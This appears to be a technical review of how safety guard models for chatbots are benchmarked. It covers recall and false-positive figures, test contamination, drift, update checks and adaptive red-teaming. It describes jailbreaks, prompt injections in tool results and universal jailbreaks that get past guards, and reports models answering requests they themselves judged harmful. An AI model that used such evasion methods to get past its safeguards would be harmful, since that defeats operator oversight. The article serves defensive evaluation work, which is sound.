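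Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its third label, "controversial", as harmful. If the label were counted as safe, Qwen3Guard would rank tenth. Its recall would fall from 84% to 47% and its precision would rise from 69% to 89%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7% instead of 46%. It would still catch nearly twice as much harmful content as gpt-oss-safeguard at about the same false-positive rate, so it seems to be the better guard on this set, though by a smaller margin than their recall figures of 84% and 25% suggest. The published ROC-AUC figures cannot be used to settle such comparisons, because they match the average of recall and specificity at each guard's single setting.

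The labels are a bigger problem. All 35,938 harmless prompts and 31,583 of the 43,393 harmful ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Software called Perspective API had scored each opening, and the rest of its sentence, from 0 to 1 for several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two scores for each kind and labelled the prompt harmful if the highest average was above 0.5.

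The guards, however, were given only the opening. If an opening scores 0.2 and the rest of the sentence scores 0.9, the average is 0.55, so a guard that passes the mild opening is counted as missing a harmful prompt. If the opening scores 0.75 and the rest scores 0.1, the average is 0.43, and flagging the opening counts as a false alarm.

Many labels could also easily have gone the other way. About 56% of the RealToxicityPrompts items score between 0.4 and 0.6, based on how many prompts Harsh and colleagues report would be harmful at other cut-offs. When they raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, Llama Guard 4's recall rose from 33% to 50% and Qwen3Guard's from 84% to 92%, although neither guard's verdicts changed. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall at every cut-off, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5.

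Every harmless prompt is half a sentence of moderately rude web text that scored below the cut-off. Few chatbot users send prompts like these, so the false-positive rates are a poor guide to how often the guard models would wrongly flag prompts to an ordinary chatbot.

### Misses that are disagreements about policy

Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 19% of the harassment and 12% of the profanity. Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on keywords and overlooks implicit harm. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that Meta's list of hazards has no category for profanity, so when Llama Guard follows its own policy and passes a swear word, the test counts it as a miss. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the prompts in HarmBench and 93% of those in StrongREJECT, two collections of requests that a language model should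 clearly refuse.

Differences in policy don't explain every miss. Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard instructions for the test's own categories, but it caught only 37% of the violent prompts and 36% of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which has human labels. Some of those labels may also fit the test poorly, because the BeaverTails annotators judged questions together with answers, while the guards were given only the prompts. But WildGuard caught 93% of the same items, so gpt-oss-safeguard either missed a lot of real harm or did badly with these particular instructions.

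An operator can estimate how much of a guard's miss rate comes from policy differences by relabelling the test items under the product's own rules. Suppose a guard misses 30 of 100 supposedly harmful prompts. Reviewers reread all 100 and decide that 18 of the missed prompts and 2 of the caught ones break no rule. The guard has then missed 12 of 80 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 15% instead of 30%. The reviewers have to reread the caught prompts and the supposedly harmless ones too, because correcting the misses alone can only make the guard look better. They should also not know which prompts the guard flagged.

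Llama Guard's 12% recall on profanity is a failure for a children's app that forbids swearing, regardless of what Meta intended the guard to do.

### Specialised guards against general models

Buyers can also ask a general model whether a prompt is harmful instead of using a specialised guard. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that general models did this better than specialised guards. The title refers to a familiar observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specially designed ones.

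Their test, BELLS, has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. The overall score leaves out the borderline prompts:

score = ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ¼ × recall on direct requests + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. It caught about 87% of both jailbreaks and direct harmful requests and flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. All six general models scored at least 0.825, while the five specialised systems scored between 0.646 and 0.820. Protect AI's LLM Guard caught 80% of jailbreaks but only 0.2% of direct harmful requests. It still scored 0.70 because a guard that flags nothing gets 0.5.

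Some details of the comparison weaken these results as evidence against specialised guards. LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard are jailbreak detectors, so they aren't designed to catch a plain request for help with a crime. The best of the five guards, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 also produced the first round of labels, which may have helped it rank first, even though people checked the harmful and borderline items. Guards designed to catch ordinary harmful content did much better on direct requests than LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, though still worse than GPT-4. Lakera Guard, which is built to detect both jailbreaks and harmful content, caught about 67% of these requests. Llama Guard 4, which the researchers tested only on direct requests, caught about 63%.

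Mariaccia and colleagues also compared each general model's verdicts with its behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its verdict on about 30% of prompts, often because it answered a request that it had classified as harmful. Mistral Large's did so on more than 50%. Even a second call asking the same model to classify the prompt could therefore stop some harmful answers.

*BELLS-O*, which shares an author with the 2025 study, tests 33 systems from 17 developers, including many more specialised guards for ordinary content. Its main set has 1,100 harmful prompts in eleven categories and 300 harmless ones. The authors wrote 300 of the harmful prompts, took 420 from public datasets and generated 380 with a language model. A second set has 1,300 exchanges with responses from an uncensored model. Every item is meant to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Two authors approved each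 prompt, but nobody outside the team labelled the data. One author checked only 200 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges.

The table gives some of the results. Costs are in US dollars per 1,000 items when the guard processes one item at a time. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, delay and cost are averages over both tasks.

| Task | Guard | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
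| Prompts | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| Prompts | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Prompts | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| Prompts | Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| Responses | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |
| Responses | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
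| Responses | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
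| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |

On ordinary harmful content, the best specialised guards and the best general models perform about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between the two types. This revises the 2025 study's conclusion, and the choice of guards probably explains much of the change. Llama Guard 4 and Lakera Guard, which were in both studies, again trailed the leaders in *BELLS-O*. Llama Guard 4 missed 30% of harmful prompts, and Lakera Guard flagged 20% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard, which each caught more than 92% of harmful prompts in *BELLS-O*, were not in the 2025 study.

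Most guards that did poorly on prompts did better on responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74% on prompts and 91% on responses, and Llama Guard 4 scored 70% and 82%. GPT-5.2 caught 67% of the self-harm prompts but 95% of the self-harm exchanges. A detailed harmful answer leaves less doubt than a short question. The responses may also be easier than real ones, because the researchers told the model that wrote them to be as harmful as possible, and later rewording removed some of the cautious phrases.

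The median specialised guard is about five times faster than the median general model on these two tasks. Part of the difference is that timings for guards run on the researchers' own hardware exclude network delay. Among services reached over the internet, the specialised ones are about three times faster.

Cost is harder to compare. In a conference abstract covering 28 systems, Waibl and colleagues reported that specialised guards cost about a tenth as much as general models. The later version, which covers 33 systems, drops this claim. Qwen3Guard costs $0.13 per 1,000 prompts if a rented processor handles them one at a time, about twice as much as gpt-oss-120b. On a cheaper processor that handles 512 at once, it costs $0.004. A busy service can fill such batches, but a small one may pay for a processor that is idle most of the day.

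### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

For jailbreaks, *BELLS-O* compares fourteen general models with five specialised detectors on four datasets. Three of the datasets also contain harmless requests written like jailbreaks, such as a question about gardening inside an elaborate fictional scenario. The median false-positive rate on these requests was 50.4% for the specialised detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, but flagged 82% of the harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors respond to the form of a jailbreak more than to what the person wants.

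With only five detectors, the median is the rate of the middle one, LLM Guard. Many of the harmless requests are also similar, since all 836 in one of the three datasets are built around the same sentence. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 detectors averaged 31% and 26% largely because of this dataset. They flagged only 13% and 12% on the set that Waibl and colleagues built.

The false-positive rates again depend on policy. *BELLS-O* labels a harmless question in jailbreak form as harmless. The operator of a banking assistant might want to block every such message, since hardly any customer would write one, and would then count most of Lakera Guard's false positives as correct. The same blocking would be unacceptable for a fiction-writing service.

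Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9%, but GPT-5.4 also had lower recall, at 86% compared with 90.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate of 14.4% includes requests that Anthropic's own safety classifiers stopped before the model gave a verdict. The rate is 3.5% without those requests, so the test partly measured the classifiers rather than the model. These figures are all averages, and results varied widely between jailbreak techniques. The median recall of all 19 systems on one technique was 11.6%.

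*BELLS-O* does not show whether Qwen3Guard or WildGuard would do better than a general model on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues did not test either guard on the jailbreak sets, because they ran most specialised systems only on the task each was mainly built for.

Prompt injection is text that tries to replace an application's instructions with an attacker's own, for example from inside a document that the model has to summarise. Two specialised detectors were best at catching it. One of them, PIGuard, caught 92% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69%. However, Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether the text was harmful, and an injection that only tells a model to ignore its instructions may not look harmful. In one of the two datasets, where many injections are this mild, the best general model caught 50% and PIGuard caught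 85%. In the other, GPT-5.2 caught 96% and PIGuard caught 99%. Asking the general models specifically about prompt injection might close much of the gap.

### Traces of the model that wrote the test

In the first run of *BELLS-O*, Ministral 3B won by a wide margin, catching about 97% of harmful prompts. This was suspicious for such a small model, and Waibl and colleagues noticed that an uncensored version of another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. They suspected that a model can pick up regularities in text written by a related model, and that Ministral was partly detecting the other model's style.

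To test this, they trained an older, unrelated model to rewrite the 380 synthetic prompts in a more human style and ran the guards again. Ministral's recall fell from 97% to 94%, while no other guard's score moved much. If the rewritten prompts were harder in general, the other guards' scores should have changed too. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had been rewritten, so a three-point fall overall means a fall of roughly nine points on those prompts.

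After the rewriting, the synthetic prompts were still slightly easier than the rest for 20 of 24 guards, typically by about 3 points. The guards built on Mistral models no longer stood out, with gaps of 1 to 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gaps, at 20 and 12 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select the synthetic prompts, and its selection may have favoured ones that are easy for Claude models to judge. But OpenAI's moderation service, which was not used in the selection, had a gap of 10 points, so the synthetic prompts may simply be easier for guards with low recall.

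The responses cannot be checked this way because a model generated all of them, so Ministral's first place on that set is somewhat doubtful. Even if the ranking is right, its false-positive rate of 6.9% would rule it out for most products.

Nearly every guard also did better on prompts from public datasets than on those the authors wrote by hand. WildGuard caught 97% of the public prompts and 85% of the hand-written ones. Guards may have trained on similar public data, a possibility that *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also raises. A careful evaluator reports recall separately for human-written and generated items, and names the model used to generate the latter.

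### Why the same guards score so differently

Seven kinds of guard appear in both of the large 2026 comparisons. The table gives the *BELLS-O* results for prompts only.

| Guard | Recall, Harsh and colleagues | False-positive rate | Recall, Waibl and colleagues | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 84% | 46% | 95% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 47% | 7% | 82% | not reported |
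| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77% | 31% | 88% | 0.1% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 33% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 93% | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 18% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 70% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 25% | 7% | 89% | 0.0% |

The main reason is the choice of test items, as Qwen3Guard shows most clearly. Harsh and colleagues tested the version with 4 billion parameters and Waibl and colleagues the one with 8 billion, but size is unlikely to matter nearly as much as the items, since even the version with 0.6 billion caught 93% in *BELLS-O*. Harsh and colleagues used many sentence fragments close to the line between harmful and harmless, which is the kind of content the "controversial" label is meant for. Counting that label as harmful raised recall by 37 points and the false alarm rate by about 39 points. *BELLS-O* has only clear cases, so the same choice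 raised recall by 13 points and added no false alarms. Live traffic contains both kinds of content, so an operator should expect results between the two.

Unlike the other models, ShieldGemma had much lower recall on the easier set, *BELLS-O*. It caught 3% of the hate speech there, compared with 65% in the test by Harsh and colleagues. Differences between the test items are unlikely to explain this gap. ShieldGemma checks text against whatever guideline its prompt contains, and the two teams probably used different guidelines, so its scores reflect the set-up more than the model.

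Even the ranking of the guards is only partly the same in the two comparisons. Qwen3Guard has the highest recall in both. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guards, also found that guards built on Qwen models generally did better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. But gpt-oss-safeguard comes last of these seven in one comparison and ahead of Nemotron Safety Guard in the other.

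A buyer can reasonably use these results to draw up a shortlist. For ordinary harmful content in English, there is no good evidence that a large general model catches more than the best small specialised guards, which answer faster. Recall in each harm category is a better basis for choosing between the leading models than a difference of a point or two in overall recall. GPT-5.2 caught 90% of all harmful prompts in *BELLS-O* but only 64% of the hate speech, while Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% in every category. Each category has only 100 prompts, so differences below about ten points may be due to chance. For jailbreaks, a general model is the safer choice if users have legitimate reasons to write unusual prompts.

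Before making a final choice, a buyer needs to test the guards on its own prompts, labelled under its own policy. The test set can contain fairly few harmful prompts. For example, if two guards disagree on 30 of 300 harmful prompts, and one is right on 21 of those and the other on 9, McNemar's statistic is 4.0, just above the usual cut-off of 3.84. A set of this size can therefore distinguish two guards whose recall differs by about four points. Measuring the false-positive rate takes thousands of harmless prompts, but these are easy to collect from the product's own traffic.

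## Testing on content the guard has not seen before

A guard can score well on a public test set and still miss much of the harmful content it receives after release. One possible reason is contamination, meaning that the test items, or close copies of them, were in the guard's training data. Another is that new harmful requests can differ from old ones in topic, wording, language and length, and a guard that has learned the old patterns may not recognise the new ones. It matters which reason explains a disappointing result, because contamination is a fault in the test and trouble with unfamiliar content is a fault in the guard.

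### Test items in the training data

PIGuard, the detector that did so well on prompt injection in the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, had training data contaminated with inputs from BIPIA, a public set of emails, tables and code with injected instructions. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which the injections are in the results that an agent's tools return.

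Training a guard on the attacks helped only if they had the same format as in the test. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside customer-service records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both sets of tool results. Its training data did not overlap with any of the tests, but it included inputs that looked like tool results. The detector caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in the customer-service records, but only 38% of those in BIPIA.

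Searching for exact copies finds only some of the contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also counts new items built on a template that appears many times in the model's training data. A guard developer may not know what the base model, the general language model from which the guard was built, was trained on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether current base models write out public test items word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9.1% of HumanEval, a programming test. The paper covers tests of general ability, but public safety prompts are also on the web and could be in training data too.

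### Ten guards on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, and Young suggests it may be the better choice where new attacks are likely.

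Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because the two groups have different shares of harmful prompts. The public prompts include 500 harmless ones, while the new prompts include only 10. A guard that rarely flags anything gets most of the 500 right, so its accuracy can fall sharply on the new prompts even if it detects harmful prompts equally well in both groups. The paper's totals are enough to estimate recall, the share of harmful prompts a guard flags, to within a narrow range. The exact figure depends on how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each guard allowed.

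| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, although its recall barely changed. Granite Guardian 3.2's recall was also steady, at about half. Granite Guardian caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it got 34% of all harmless prompts wrong, against 9% for Qwen3Guard. The paper reports that Granite Guardian let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts. Since it caught only about half of them, this suggests that more than a third of its replies to harmful prompts contained no readable verdict.

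Qwen3Guard's recall still fell by more than 50 points, but contamination is only one possible explanation. Another is that the new prompts are subtler. Most public prompts ask openly for something harmful, whereas many of the new ones resemble ordinary professional requests. On average, the ten guards let through 87% of the 28 new prompts framed as business requests, but only 8–24% of the prompts in each category of JailbreakBench, a public set. They also let through 46% of the jailbreaks collected from public forums in 2022 and 2023, which developers could have used for training as easily as JailbreakBench. This suggests that a prompt's style affects recall even when the prompt is public.

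Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt shown in the paper asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many operators would want to allow. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination and that the new prompts were written in styles expected to succeed. The results are good evidence that guards miss subtle requests, but they don't show how much of Qwen3Guard's public score comes from training on the test.

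A second guard can help a tester tell whether recall fell because of contamination or because the new test set is harder. Suppose guard A finished training before the old set was published and guard B finished afterwards, so only B could have trained on it. Neither has seen the new set. If A's recall falls from 80% on the old set to 70% on the new one, the new set is probably about 10 points harder. If B's recall falls from 95% to 70%, contamination may explain the other 15 points. This works only if the new items are about equally harder for both guards, so the tester should collect both sets in the same way and match them for topic and directness.

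### Tests in order of time

The most direct way to measure how a guard's performance changes over time is to train it on material from before a certain date and test it on later material. Few published studies do this. The main one for language models is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The study trained a detector with 3 billion parameters on the first month and tested it on the other nine. The share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

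With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. Versions retrained weekly or monthly caught 99.7%, so the detector that was not retrained missed about 18 times as many.

The dates are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks, favouring those that were popular or rising at the time, and attached a different harmful request to each. A detector that had learned one popular jailbreak would therefore encounter it again many times. The researchers also left out multi-turn conversations and assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. The next section covers attackers who do adapt. The study shows that a guard's performance can decline within months, but the rate of decline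 it found may not apply to a guard in 2026.

Sudden changes hurt detection far more than this gradual one. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the 2023 data. It caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only jailbreaks that produced harmful answers.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small toxicity classifier on earlier comments from a public collection and set its threshold for 85% recall. On comments from 2017, recall was almost unchanged at 84.5%. The share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by about three percentage points, but a standard measure of change in the text as a whole stayed well below its alarm level. Toxic comments may change more slowly than jailbreaks, because people need new jailbreaks once the old ones stop working.

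*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026. On six threats that appeared in customer traffic over the next three months, the guard's F1 ranged from 22% to 84%. Sangfor chose those threats because the guard was failing on them, so the figures show how badly a new guard can do on particular content within weeks of its release, but not how much its overall recall fell.

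### Holding out whole datasets and kinds of harm

Most test data has no reliable dates, but a tester can still keep an entire source or kind of harm out of training and use it only for the test. This is much stricter than the usual method of mixing all the data and setting aside a random tenth, which puts near-copies in both the training and test sets.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes as guards in two ways, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With random splits, a probe on Llama 3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained the probe on the other 17, the AUROC on the held-out data was 0.912. The chance that the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

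The probe had partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets in this test contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, such as a collection of company emails. A probe can therefore do well by learning that anything formatted like those emails is safe. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Four standard remedies, including giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found the same weakness in probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other data.

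Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested a small classifier on types of attack left out of its training data. The dataset has 5,441 artificial prompts in 16 categories, and its harmless prompts include many words typical of attacks, so vocabulary alone is not enough to identify an attack. The classifier scored 100% on a random split but 75.5% on a test that included three new attack types, where flagging everything would have scored 66%. It still caught every prompt injection of the two main kinds in its training data, but only 18% of the prompts of one new type. ProtectAI's public detector caught all the prompts of that new type and about 80% of the two main kinds. Both detectors started from the same base model, so the difference is probably due to their training data.

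*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard's detection rate also fell, to as low as 12%, on types of jailbreak absent from its training data.

Testers should also hold out some kinds of harmless content. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails in Liu's tests, but 30% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo and 67% of those in the customer-service records. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. False-positive rates on one set of tool results predicted those on the other fairly well, but detection rates did so poorly. An operator can therefore learn more about false-positive rates than about detection rates from someone else's test, if the content has a similar format.

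### Other languages and longer texts

There is less evidence about languages than about kinds of attack. Young tested only English, and Akhi had just eight harmful and eight harmless prompts in other languages. Ming and colleagues had one test set entirely in Chinese, on which Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 93%, Llama Guard 3 had 59% and the larger ShieldGemma had 40%. They attribute part of the gap to Llama Guard and ShieldGemma being centred on English. But the set contains jailbreaks in an unusual style of Chinese, so language is not the only difference.

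A better test would translate the same harmful and harmless items into each language and have native speakers check the labels. If a guard caught 90% of the harmful items in English and 70% in Swahili at the same threshold, the topics could not explain the difference. The tester would also need to compare false-positive rates, because a guard might flag most text in an unfamiliar language.

Long inputs can also exceed a guard's token limit. Akhi's classifier reads only the first 256 tokens, so it misses any harmful instruction after that point. Meta's Prompt Guard has a limit of 512 tokens. Piet and colleagues split longer prompts into segments and used the highest segment score. This covers the whole text but creates more chances for a false alarm, as a longer conversation does. A test of only short prompts would not reveal either problem.

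### Private tests and failures nobody has listed

Once a test set is public, developers can train their guards on it, and it may no longer show how they handle new content. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a collection of tests that would keep changing. The first of its three parts would use existing datasets to compare guards on well-known failures such as jailbreaks. The second, "emerging failure tests", would consist of many small tests built from recent research, online forums and reports of vulnerabilities. The third would cover more complex systems, such as agents.

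The emerging failure tests were meant to estimate how a guard would handle problems its developers had not thought of. Independent organisations would keep some of the tests private and run them on the guards. New tests would be added continually, and older ones would move into the first part as the failures became familiar. A failure that testers have already found can stand in for an unknown one if the guard's developers had not heard of it when they trained the guard, so the date of each failure matters as well as its content.

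Dorn and colleagues built only one test, for the third part. It has 200 records of language models playing text adventure games, and in half of the records the model was instructed to behave unethically. The later *BELLS-O* compares guards mainly on known types of failure, so it doesn't fill the gap.

Private test sets also become less useful over time, because a tester who runs one on a guard hosted by its developer has to send the developer every prompt, and the developer may keep them. Testers therefore need to add new items from time to time. Reusing some old items in each round helps show whether a fall in recall on the whole set happened because the guard got worse or because the new items were harder.

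### How many examples an update needs

When a guard misses something new, the usual remedy is to add examples of it to the training data, and very few real examples may be enough. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write about 1,000 variants per strategy, and trained Llama Guard 2 on the variants together with harmless prompts. Attacks using the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using modified versions of the strategies that the guard had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often. Generating more variants helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped modestly.

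Akhi added 24 training examples of two of the withheld attack types, which raised accuracy on the affected part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the old kinds nor a larger model made a comparable difference. A program generated the training and test prompts from the same patterns, so 24 examples would probably help less against real attacks, which are more varied.

Sangfor's updates come closer to normal practice. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which language models expand into about 4,000 harmful and harmless training items. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. For requests about gambling, recall rose from 43% to 99% and the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. For one type of jailbreak, recall was already 97%, but the guard also flagged 67% of harmless prompts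 written in the same style. The update cut that to 1.7%. Over two months, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

Updating the guard for one threat did little to prepare it for the next. Its F1 on the sixth threat was 58% before any updates, 69% after updates for the other five, and 97% after an update for the sixth. An operator who relies on updates will therefore have poor detection for a while whenever a new threat appears, and how long that lasts depends mostly on how quickly somebody notices the misses.

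A guard can sometimes be retrained on its own labels. Piet and colleagues did this with their detector each week and got the same recall as with human labels, 99.7%. But when they started with one week of labelled data instead of a month and retrained every two months, the detector was no better than one they never updated. A guard retrained this way also cannot learn to detect an attack that it consistently labels as harmless.

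To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second check. When a prompt has led to a harmful answer, the check tests whether the same wording also makes a model answer other harmful requests. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one new kind and 79% of the other. Analysts could add the attacks it finds to the guard's training data.

### Checks before releasing an update

A newer version of a detector may be worse for a particular product even if it is better on average, because an update can weaken detection of older threats or increase false alarms. On harmless tool results in AgentDojo, Liu measured a false-positive rate of 3.5% for ProtectAI's first version and 30.1% for its second. Between the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard and the larger model of its second, recall on AgentDojo rose from 9.5% to 69.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, but recall on BIPIA fell from 36.0%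 to 10.4%.

A guard can also raise its recall simply by flagging more content. Xin and colleagues updated their comment classifier with 800 examples, chosen mainly because the old version was likely to get them wrong. On the 2017 comments, recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, and their figures imply that the false-positive rate stayed at about 21%. On a different hate speech dataset, recall rose from 71% to 85%, but the implied false-positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Peng and colleagues controlled for this by resetting the threshold after training, so that the guard refused about as many harmless prompts as before.

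Sangfor releases an update to its guard only if F1 reaches 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. It retrains the guard from the base model each time, using the examples kept from every previous update. After six updates, F1 on each of the first five threats was at most 0.6 points below its level when the guard first learned that threat. On six general test sets, the updated guard scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than the original.

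The rule allows worse results than these. Because it compares each version with the one before, a guard could lose 4 points on an old threat at every release and still pass each time. Comparing each release with a fixed reference version would prevent that. The rule also has no separate limit on false alarms. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard that caught every harmful item could flag about 10% of the harmless ones and still have an F1 of 95%.

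In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added small probes to Llama Guard 3 to correct its verdicts, then introduced ten kinds of harm that the probes had not been trained on. After each alarm, they retrained the probes on newly labelled exchanges. They accepted the update if recall fell by no more than 5 points and the false-positive rate rose by no more than 5 points. Within the labelling budget, 79 of 100 simulated episodes passed, with a median of 600 labels. Seven more passed only with larger samples.

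Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 updates that passed the check, and the median change was 1.4 points. The check used 300 labelled exchanges, which gave recall a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so chance could determine whether an update stayed within a 5-point limit. In one episode that the probes could not fix, Sandoval and Topcu retrained Llama Guard itself. Its recall rose by about 6 points, but it exceeded the false-positive limit in four of five runs. With new probes added, it met both limits in all five.

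A tolerance of 5 percentage points on false alarms would be far too loose for most live products. If the old guard flags 0.05% of harmless traffic, an update that flags 0.1% doubles the number of false alarms reviewers must check. Detecting such a small change before release takes far more than 10,000 harmless items, and so does setting the threshold.

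## Testing against people who try to get past the guard

A fixed test set cannot measure how well a guard resists someone who adjusts each request after a refusal, because people wrote its attacks before the test, usually to get past a different guard. A guard that blocks 995 of 1,000 recorded attacks has a miss rate of 0.5%, but the rate may be close to 100% for someone who finds one of the five that work and keeps using it.

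Similar guards can look much stronger in tests with fixed attacks than in tests with adaptive ones. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a guard that the company was preparing for release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. In a separate trial, people attacking a guard of similar design found 13 attacks that each got detailed answers to most of a set of weapons questions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for automated attacks. The two Claude models stopped nearly all of the fixed ones, and most successes came from programs that revised an attack after each reply.

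Recorded attacks are still useful for comparing designs, because they take little effort to run and every guard faces the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier trials to choose between probes, and the best one let through about 1.4% of the attacks. But the people who wrote those exchanges could not respond to the probe's refusals.

### Measuring resistance to a persistent attacker

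Developers therefore use red-teaming, which means asking people to try to break the running system and usually paying them if they succeed. Anthropic gives its testers a short list of dangerous questions and records how many they get answered. Someone trying to build a weapon would probably need answers to dozens of questions, so an attack that works on only one is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, which works on most or all of them.

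Each answer also needs a score, because a reply can get past the guard but contain little useful information. Anthropic uses language models to grade answers against a checklist of the details that a model without safeguards gives. In the 2026 trials, an answer counted if it got at least half of the unguarded model's score. An attack that got answers that counted for at least six of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", called a serious failure below.

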